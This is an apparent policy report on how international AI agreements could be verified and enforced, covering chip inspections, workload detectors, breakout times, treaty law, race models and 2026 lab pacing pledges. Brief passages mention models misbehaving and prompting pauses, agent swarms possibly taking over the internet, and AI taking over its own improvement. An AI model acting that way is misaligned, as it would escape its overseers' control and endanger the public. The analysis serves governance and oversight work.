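The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random from the whole directory, that the operator cannot swap or clean up a chip before they arrive, and that they recognise every irregular chip they see. If they recognised only half of them, the 95% would fall to 78%. Inspectors also cannot draw a chip that is missing from the directory, so they could examine every declared chip and still miss a secret cluster.

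Shavit used a more detailed version of this calculation to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, among 10 million chips, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips, and MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth as large as that run, so the same method would require roughly 4,600 inspectors.

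Pay could be an obstacle to hiring inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $500,000 each, 232 inspectors would cost $116 million a year, a small sum compared with the price of a large data centre. Many of them could also be lower-paid technicians who check serial numbers and seals.

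Andersson Sundén and colleagues also studied 33 arms control treaties and found that countries in bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other instead of creating an agency to do it. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked the trucks that left it. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably also begin with the two countries inspecting each other.

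### Looking for sites that nobody declared

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images for data centres. In its test sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help too, although factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

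Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings. Outsiders could not rule out that a state was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Governments could make this search easier by agreeing not to obstruct it. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow banned interference with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance, and some also banned deliberate concealment.

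### Measuring what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they could install devices to monitor it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, such as answering users' requests, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

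The test used a small model on one chip, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. At the same rate, 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine readings before they reacted. The detector also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If these are corrupt, it can miss training without any outward sign, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and keep testing the detector.

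Other devices could monitor the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that computes a hash of all this traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The lab keeps the data and the inspectors keep the hashes. Later, inspectors choose hashes at random and the lab must produce the matching data for a confidential check. By the sampling formula, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of exposing a lab that misreported 0.1% of its records.

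Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would not prevent secret training inside the data centre, but it would make the resulting model hard to get out. Inspectors would still have to watch the building to make sure it had no other connection.

Manufacturers could also build monitoring into the chips. A chip might run only approved software and keep a log of its work. Baker and colleagues think this could reveal the most about how a lab uses its chips, but it requires security that current chips lack, and labs might have to replace older chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state that feared being caught. Weaker versions might take only months.

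### Repeating part of the work

To check that a lab's records are true, inspectors could repeat some of the training. Shavit proposes that labs save copies of a model at intervals, along with the data and settings they used. Inspectors would pick a few intervals, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next copy. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

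Exact comparison is difficult because chips can round numbers differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these differences when a finished model answers requests. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that researchers had already fooled early versions of the method for checking training, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting fake records as unsolved.

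### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say that the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The methods would probably work better against a lab that is deceiving its own government, since a worried engineer could go to the local regulator. If the government itself ran the secret project, the engineer would have to contact a foreign agency and might be charged with treason. A treaty could offer whistleblowers asylum, but they would still have to get out of the country.

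### What could work now

| Method | What it can reveal | Access required | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip directory | Who owns each chip | Factory and sales records | Feasible for new chips; many older ones are hard to trace |
| Timed signals | A chip's rough location | Software on the chip | Early versions exist |
| Site inspection | Whether chips are present and intact | Entry to the data centre | Counting is possible now; activity logs need new features |
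| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | None for satellites; utilities' help for records | Usable now, mainly for large sites |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is doing undeclared work | A sensor at each chip | Prototype on one chip |
| Network gateway | Whether traffic matches the lab's records | A device on every outside connection | Design only |
| Monitoring inside chips | Detailed logs of their work | Control over chip software | Two to five years for strong versions |
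| Repeated training | Whether records of a run are true | Confidential use of the lab's data | Still a research problem |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and secret projects | Contact with staff | Ready, but results are uncertain |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could verify some agreements with existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. An early agreement could therefore rely on inspectors stationed at the largest data centres, though this would be more intrusive than a finished system of sensors.

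Few people are working on this technology. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people and reports that mainland China had essentially no research community preparing to verify AI treaties. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept American devices that their own engineers have not studied. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which would give both countries' engineers a reason to start work on them.

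### Keeping the lab's secrets

A lab would worry that inspectors might steal its model weights, training methods or customers' data, and the inspectors would worry that the lab was showing them a fake. Counting chips avoids much of this conflict. Shavit suggests that a lab could remove a server's storage before sending the server to a neutral site for examination.

The lab needs more protection when inspectors repeat training or test a model's abilities. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The lab would load its data, an agreed program would run the check, and only the result would leave. A pass-or-fail result contains one bit of information, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so even thousands of such results could not leak the model.

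The two sides would still have to agree on whose computers to trust. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* presents three options:

- The lab repeats the work inside an enclosure that the inspectors control.
- The inspectors repeat it inside an enclosure that the lab controls.
- The lab supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

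Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs were still too inefficient for the largest training runs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends that each government use computers it trusts and that the two compare results, so they do not need a machine that both consider safe.

Some chips already offer Confidential Computing, a feature meant to let two parties run a program on their combined data without revealing that data to each other. The British AI institute has piloted it with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret from the lab. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could contain dangerous information, and a lab that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

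### Whether there is time to react

Inspectors must find a violation early enough for governments to stop it. Breakout time is how long a cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability, and for a compute cap it is:

breakout time = compute limit ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

In the invented case of States A and B, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took about 290 days on 10,000 H100s and about 29 days on 100,000. If inspectors need 30 days to notice suspicious activity, the accused government has 14 days to explain, a special inspection takes 30 days and the other governments need 30 more to decide what to do, the whole process takes 104 days. By then, a lab with 10,000 chips would be just over a third of the way through its run, while a lab with 100,000 would have finished 75 days earlier, leaving governments to deal with a model that its owners could copy within hours.

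At that speed, governments could stop a run only if the cluster had fewer than about 28,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites larger than that. A lower limit on training leaves even less time, because 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. For a limit that low, inspectors would need to monitor clusters continuously and be able to switch them off. A cheating lab might also start from a model on which it had lawfully used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would then need only a tenth as much time to reach 10²⁶.

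The time available would also shrink if labs kept buying chips during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which computing power doubles every six months. A rival that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.74 months. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan's inputs are assumptions, so these dates are not forecasts, but they suggest that an agreement to stop training should also limit the growth of computing power, or at least pay for better monitoring each year.

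### A lab that deceives its government

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared training run in a data centre in State A. International law does not automatically treat a company's actions as the state's own. But if A promised not to permit such runs, it has a duty to prevent them and to act when it learns of one. State B would have to find out whether A knew about the run, failed to look, or ordered it.

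Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help judge whether a government was complicit in a lab's violation. A government can usually discover a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do. If government A reports an illicit training run, stops it and prosecutes the lab, it was probably a victim too, and government B would gain little by abandoning the agreement. If A says nothing, B has reason to suspect it, although A's regulator may simply have been incompetent.

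In either case, governments would normally consult each other first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission in 1972 where they could discuss compliance in private. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, governments could then demand a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. The shutdown should come early, even while the facts are in dispute, because a paused run gets no closer to the limit. If the suspicion proved wrong, the other members could compensate the lab for the lost time.

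Governments may also hesitate to accuse another government of a breach. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that countries tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically. An automatic trigger would be especially useful in an agreement between the United States and China, because any suspected violator would itself be a great power.

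### Suspending the agreement

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual legal response to a serious breach. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. China is a party to the convention, and the United States, which is not, accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

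When one member of a multilateral treaty breaches it, the other members can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member except the violator can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. This last rule suits arms control, because one country's secret weapon can threaten all the others, and a secret frontier model might do the same.

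The normal procedure for suspending a treaty is slow. Except in cases of special urgency, a government must give at least three months' notice, and the other party can object and start a dispute. A lab with 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in those three months. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid this delay by writing a faster procedure into the treaty.

Suspension also has a serious drawback. It would free State B's labs to train larger models, which might restore the balance between the two countries but would leave both without a limit. B could instead suspend only some of its promises, for example by withholding computing power or technology it had agreed to share.

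### Withholding chips and imposing sanctions

Countries that supply chips could stop selling to the violator. This would weaken its future training runs, but it could still finish the current one with the chips it already had. Chip denial is therefore more useful as a threat made in advance than as a response to a breach. It is also less effective against China, which already has limited access to American chips.

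Sanctions could freeze a lab's foreign assets, cut it off from banks or punish companies that deal with it. They would work best against a lab that had deceived its own government, because that government might help enforce them. A government that had ordered the violation could instead compensate the lab for its losses.

The IAEA refers serious nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If an AI agreement relied on the Council too, the United States or China could veto any measure against itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by letting a party trigger a procedure that restored UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. An AI agreement could also restore penalties automatically, but 30 days would be too long to stop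 the run on 100,000 chips.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals can deter each other without an agreement, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, others would sabotage its project, by covert cyberattack or perhaps by bombing data centres. They consider sabotage relatively easy and say the leading AI powers already face this threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that fear of sabotage could lead states to restrain their own projects before anyone attacked.

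Such a threat requires no treaty, inspector or UN vote. It could also persuade governments to accept inspections, to prove to nervous rivals that they had nothing worth attacking. But it can deter a project only if rivals are able to detect it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in the magazine *AI Frontiers* in 2025 that rivals might miss a dangerous project or misread a harmless one as dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on hidden sites support that worry.

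Three analysts at RAND, an American research institute, also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a lab might soon achieve. States that feared such a strike would have a reason to hide their clusters, which would make verification harder. The damage might also be temporary if the lab had copies of its model elsewhere.

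Bombing another country's data centre would ordinarily violate the UN Charter unless the attacker could justify it as self-defence or the Security Council had authorised it. It would be particularly dangerous if a lab had deceived its own government, because the attack would fall on a state that had meant to comply. Sabotage could also be hard to tell from an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, so a government might retaliate for an attack that nobody had ordered.

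### Leaving lawfully

A country can also leave a treaty without breaching it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if they explain which extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. The United States accused Russia of violating the 1987 missile treaty and left it in August 2019, six months after giving notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires 12 months' notice.

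Other members cannot treat a lawful withdrawal as a breach, but they can stop selling chips to the country or lift the limits on their own labs. They would need to act during the notice period, because a country could build up 100,000 H100s for permitted work, give notice, and finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run 29 days after its obligations ended.

The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring a country to give up its large clusters before it leaves. A milder treaty could let suppliers reclaim or disable chips they sold under the agreement, much as the United States can demand nuclear material back in some circumstances. Either rule would be hard to enforce against a country that refused to hand anything over.

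## How an agreement changes competition among labs

Two labs can both prefer a slower race and still both refuse to slow down. Suppose each lab values the possible outcomes as follows, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | 5 | 0 |
| This lab races | 8 | 2 |

Each lab gets a payoff of 5 if both wait and 2 if both race, so each would rather both wait. But racing gives a lab 3 more than waiting if its rival waits, and 2 more if its rival races. Since racing is better whatever the rival does, both labs race and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

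An agreement with a penalty can change that choice. If inspectors catch a violation with probability p and the cheat then pays a penalty P, waiting pays when:

8 − pP < 5, or pP > 3

At p = 0.6, the penalty must exceed $5 billion. If the lab can hide its run in a secret data centre, and inspectors find only 20% of such centres, the penalty must exceed $15 billion. The draft FRONTIER Act would fine a lab up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even at the maximum, the fines would take 500 days to reach $5 billion.

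The penalty needed to deter violations changes again when the labs are in different states. The US government can fine OpenAI but has to rely on the Chinese government to punish DeepSeek, and the Chinese government would share the benefits if a Chinese lab took the lead. If the home state punished only half of the violations that inspectors found, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion instead of $5 billion. If the state secretly repaid the lab, no fine would deter it.

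Each side can also threaten to stop waiting. Suppose the rival notices the cheating after a year and starts racing too. The cheating lab gains 3 in the first year but loses 3 in every later year, because it gets 2 instead of 5. A lab that looks more than two years ahead would therefore wait even without a fine. But a lab that expects one year's head start to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation.

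### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

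A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e measures hostility, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

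se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
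| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all these cases, and lower hostility never raises it. But extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In this example, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how capable each of them is, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. An agreement that depends on inspections could spread this knowledge, which is a reason for inspectors to report whether a lab has kept to a limit without revealing how capable its models are.

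In the model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real labs release one AI system after another, watch each other, and can lose customers after an accident. The model also has no regulator or penalties, so it describes the race that an agreement would have to change.

### What later models add

Labs that can react to each other may benefit from information about their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and they risk disaster only when capability gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. If it is high, they do not race forever. According to a summary in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities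 make a slowdown harder to sustain, probably because a firm can respond to a rival speeding up only if it can see that happening. Armstrong's teams, by contrast, can use what they learn only to set their own safety level.

In Gan's own model, labs race for two separate reasons. Each wants the commercial reward for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the baseline case, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power each lab uses for capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

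If the labs stopped competing for the prize, more than 90% of that difference in risk would disappear. These figures are not measurements; they start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, ending the competition would remove 69% of the difference.

Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring labs to devote computing power to safety is also a weak substitute. Even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord.

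A lab that falls behind may be the hardest to restrain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A simple game is at best a rough guide to how a company's board would behave, but the result suggests that inspectors should watch the second-placed lab at least as closely as the leader.

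### Is it really a race?

Labs may face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone could cause a catastrophe that also destroys the winner, a lab might value racing alone at 4 instead of 8. It would then prefer to wait as long as its rival waited, and would race only if it expected the rival to race. Such labs need reassurance more than punishment, so reliable inspections might be enough without enormous fines.

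Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this reasoning to two states that could each race towards superintelligence or pause. Four situations are possible, depending on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence:

- Safe Harmony: both states pause because catastrophe would cost too much.
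- Preemption: both race because each fears the other's head start. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Trust: both would rather pause together but fear that the other will cheat.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and counts a safe victory as worth 1. If C is the cost of catastrophe on the same scale, a state certain to win the race would expect:

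0.85 − 0.15C

This turns negative once C exceeds about 5.7. Even a certain winner should then prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

Believing that the winner of an AI race will gain a decisive advantage can create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race existed, because it encourages haste and distrust. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause can be stable in more cases when the winner's advantage is smaller. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this would assume that the advantage is as large as possible. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

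But changing how people talk may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because they fear being second even more. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

### What the labs promised in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise now depends on how close rivals are, and it is weakest in a close race, when models of competition predict the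 most pressure to cut corners.

In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. His support committed the company to little, since the petition asked governments to act first.

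Amodei borrowed the petition's title for an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He did not want to halt training, and proposed three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
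2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Musk wrote "Dario is right". However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg did not endorse the whole plan.

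Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also defended what he calls a race to the top, in which good practices spread through competition. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

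OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. The commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the practice has been less impressive than the promise, because labs have let evaluators in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Who waited for whom

| When | Lab | Action or promise | Did it depend on rivals? |
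|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Weakened its promise to pause | Yes, on having a significant lead |
| June | Anthropic | Said it would slow down or pause | Yes, if others verifiably did too |
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks | No |
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | No |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic moved first; OpenAI matched it |
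| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| November | Anthropic | Said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | No |

The labs slowed down without waiting for rivals, but only briefly, and mostly after their own models had misbehaved. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said its purpose was to improve the next model's security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the post in which he announced it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have been ready to start six weeks earlier.

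Anthropic said in its June statement that it would stop for longer only if several labs in several countries stopped on the same terms and checked that the others had stopped.

### Why the labs cannot simply agree

An agreement among American labs to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is normally illegal per se, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a coordinated pause has the same form.

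Even if a court weighs an agreement's benefits, it may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence, saying that Congress had already chosen competition. A lab could argue that frontier AI threatens people who never bought anything from it, but the engineers had made a similar argument about bridges and buildings.

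The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak |
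| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate; one lab's failure still stops another's work | Stronger |
| Labs formally promise each other to pause | High | Strongest, if labs can check and punish violations |

Labs may be unable to pause in a way that is both lawful and effective, because the verification and penalties that make an agreement credible also help a plaintiff prove that it exists. Under US antitrust law, private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and states can sue even if federal officials decide not to. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, says that existing protections for joint research would only partly cover such agreements.

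The labs would also struggle to enforce an agreement themselves. A court will not order a company to honour an illegal contract, and a lab that discovers cheating can do little except start racing again. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months, but no lab did.

An act of Congress would remove most of these problems, because companies that obey a law have not conspired with each other and a regulator could punish those that cheat. A limit that covered DeepSeek would still need the Chinese government's agreement.

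### An exemption, or just guidance

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but his agency is one of the two that enforce competition law. In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown.

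OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver. He and Amodei may both be right, because they had different conversations in mind. Existing law probably lets labs share a newly discovered weakness or a method of attack, but an agreement on when to train the next model is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

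Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any lab with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the statement as a model for AI but notes that it does not settle whether labs may coordinate their pace or release dates. Such guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or US states.

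US antitrust agencies have had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the old ones in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, an essay in the aicentral newsletter. By September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

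US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. The proposal became part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg. As described, it would make an incident-reporting system easier to run but would not let the labs agree to slow down.

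### Who gains from a limit

A cap on training compute can protect whichever lab is ahead when it takes effect. Suppose one lab has already trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments then cap training at 10²⁶. The leader can keep selling its model, while a newcomer may use only a third as much compute. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the newcomer needs about a year to match that model. Governments could avoid this by setting the cap above the compute used for the largest existing model, but labs could then compete to train at least one more generation of larger models.

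Fixed costs also favour large companies. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The FRONTIER Act is meant to reduce this advantage by adding duties as a developer grows. The effect of a limit on publishing model weights would be harder to reduce, because many smaller and Chinese labs compete by publishing them.

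Critics think the leading labs want these effects. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the independence of the evaluators. It reports that the evaluator METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

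These ties are a good reason for a regulator to choose and pay the evaluators, but they do not show that the risks are invented. Amodei's November proposals would also burden Anthropic. They would let the government block a lab from using a model internally as well as from releasing it, leave states free to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A firm that only wanted protection from competitors would more likely have asked the government to bar stricter state laws and exempt companies from that liability.

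A limit can also redirect research. If governments restricted only releases, labs could keep their strongest models in-house, as Musk suggested, and competitors and the public would know less about them. If governments restricted training compute, labs would put more effort into efficient methods. Even a direct limit on compute for research delays progress less than it might seem to. In Gan's baseline, a lab that halves the share of its compute devoted to capability research reaches the final milestone in about 22 months instead of 18, because its total compute keeps growing.

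Amodei's speed limit on AI self-improvement would apply to the research itself, but there is no agreed way to measure its speed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express contrasts the idea with the arms control talks that Amodei takes as his model. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.

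Labs outside the agreement would gain time to catch up and could win customers who want newer models. To address this, Amodei proposes keeping chips from China while seeking its cooperation. Beijing responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chip controls may make a laggard less likely to overtake a leader that pauses, but they also add to the laggard's distrust.

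### What a short lead means

American closed models are ahead, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported 46.3 on the index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The gap of about 12 points does not directly show how far behind the Chinese models are in time.

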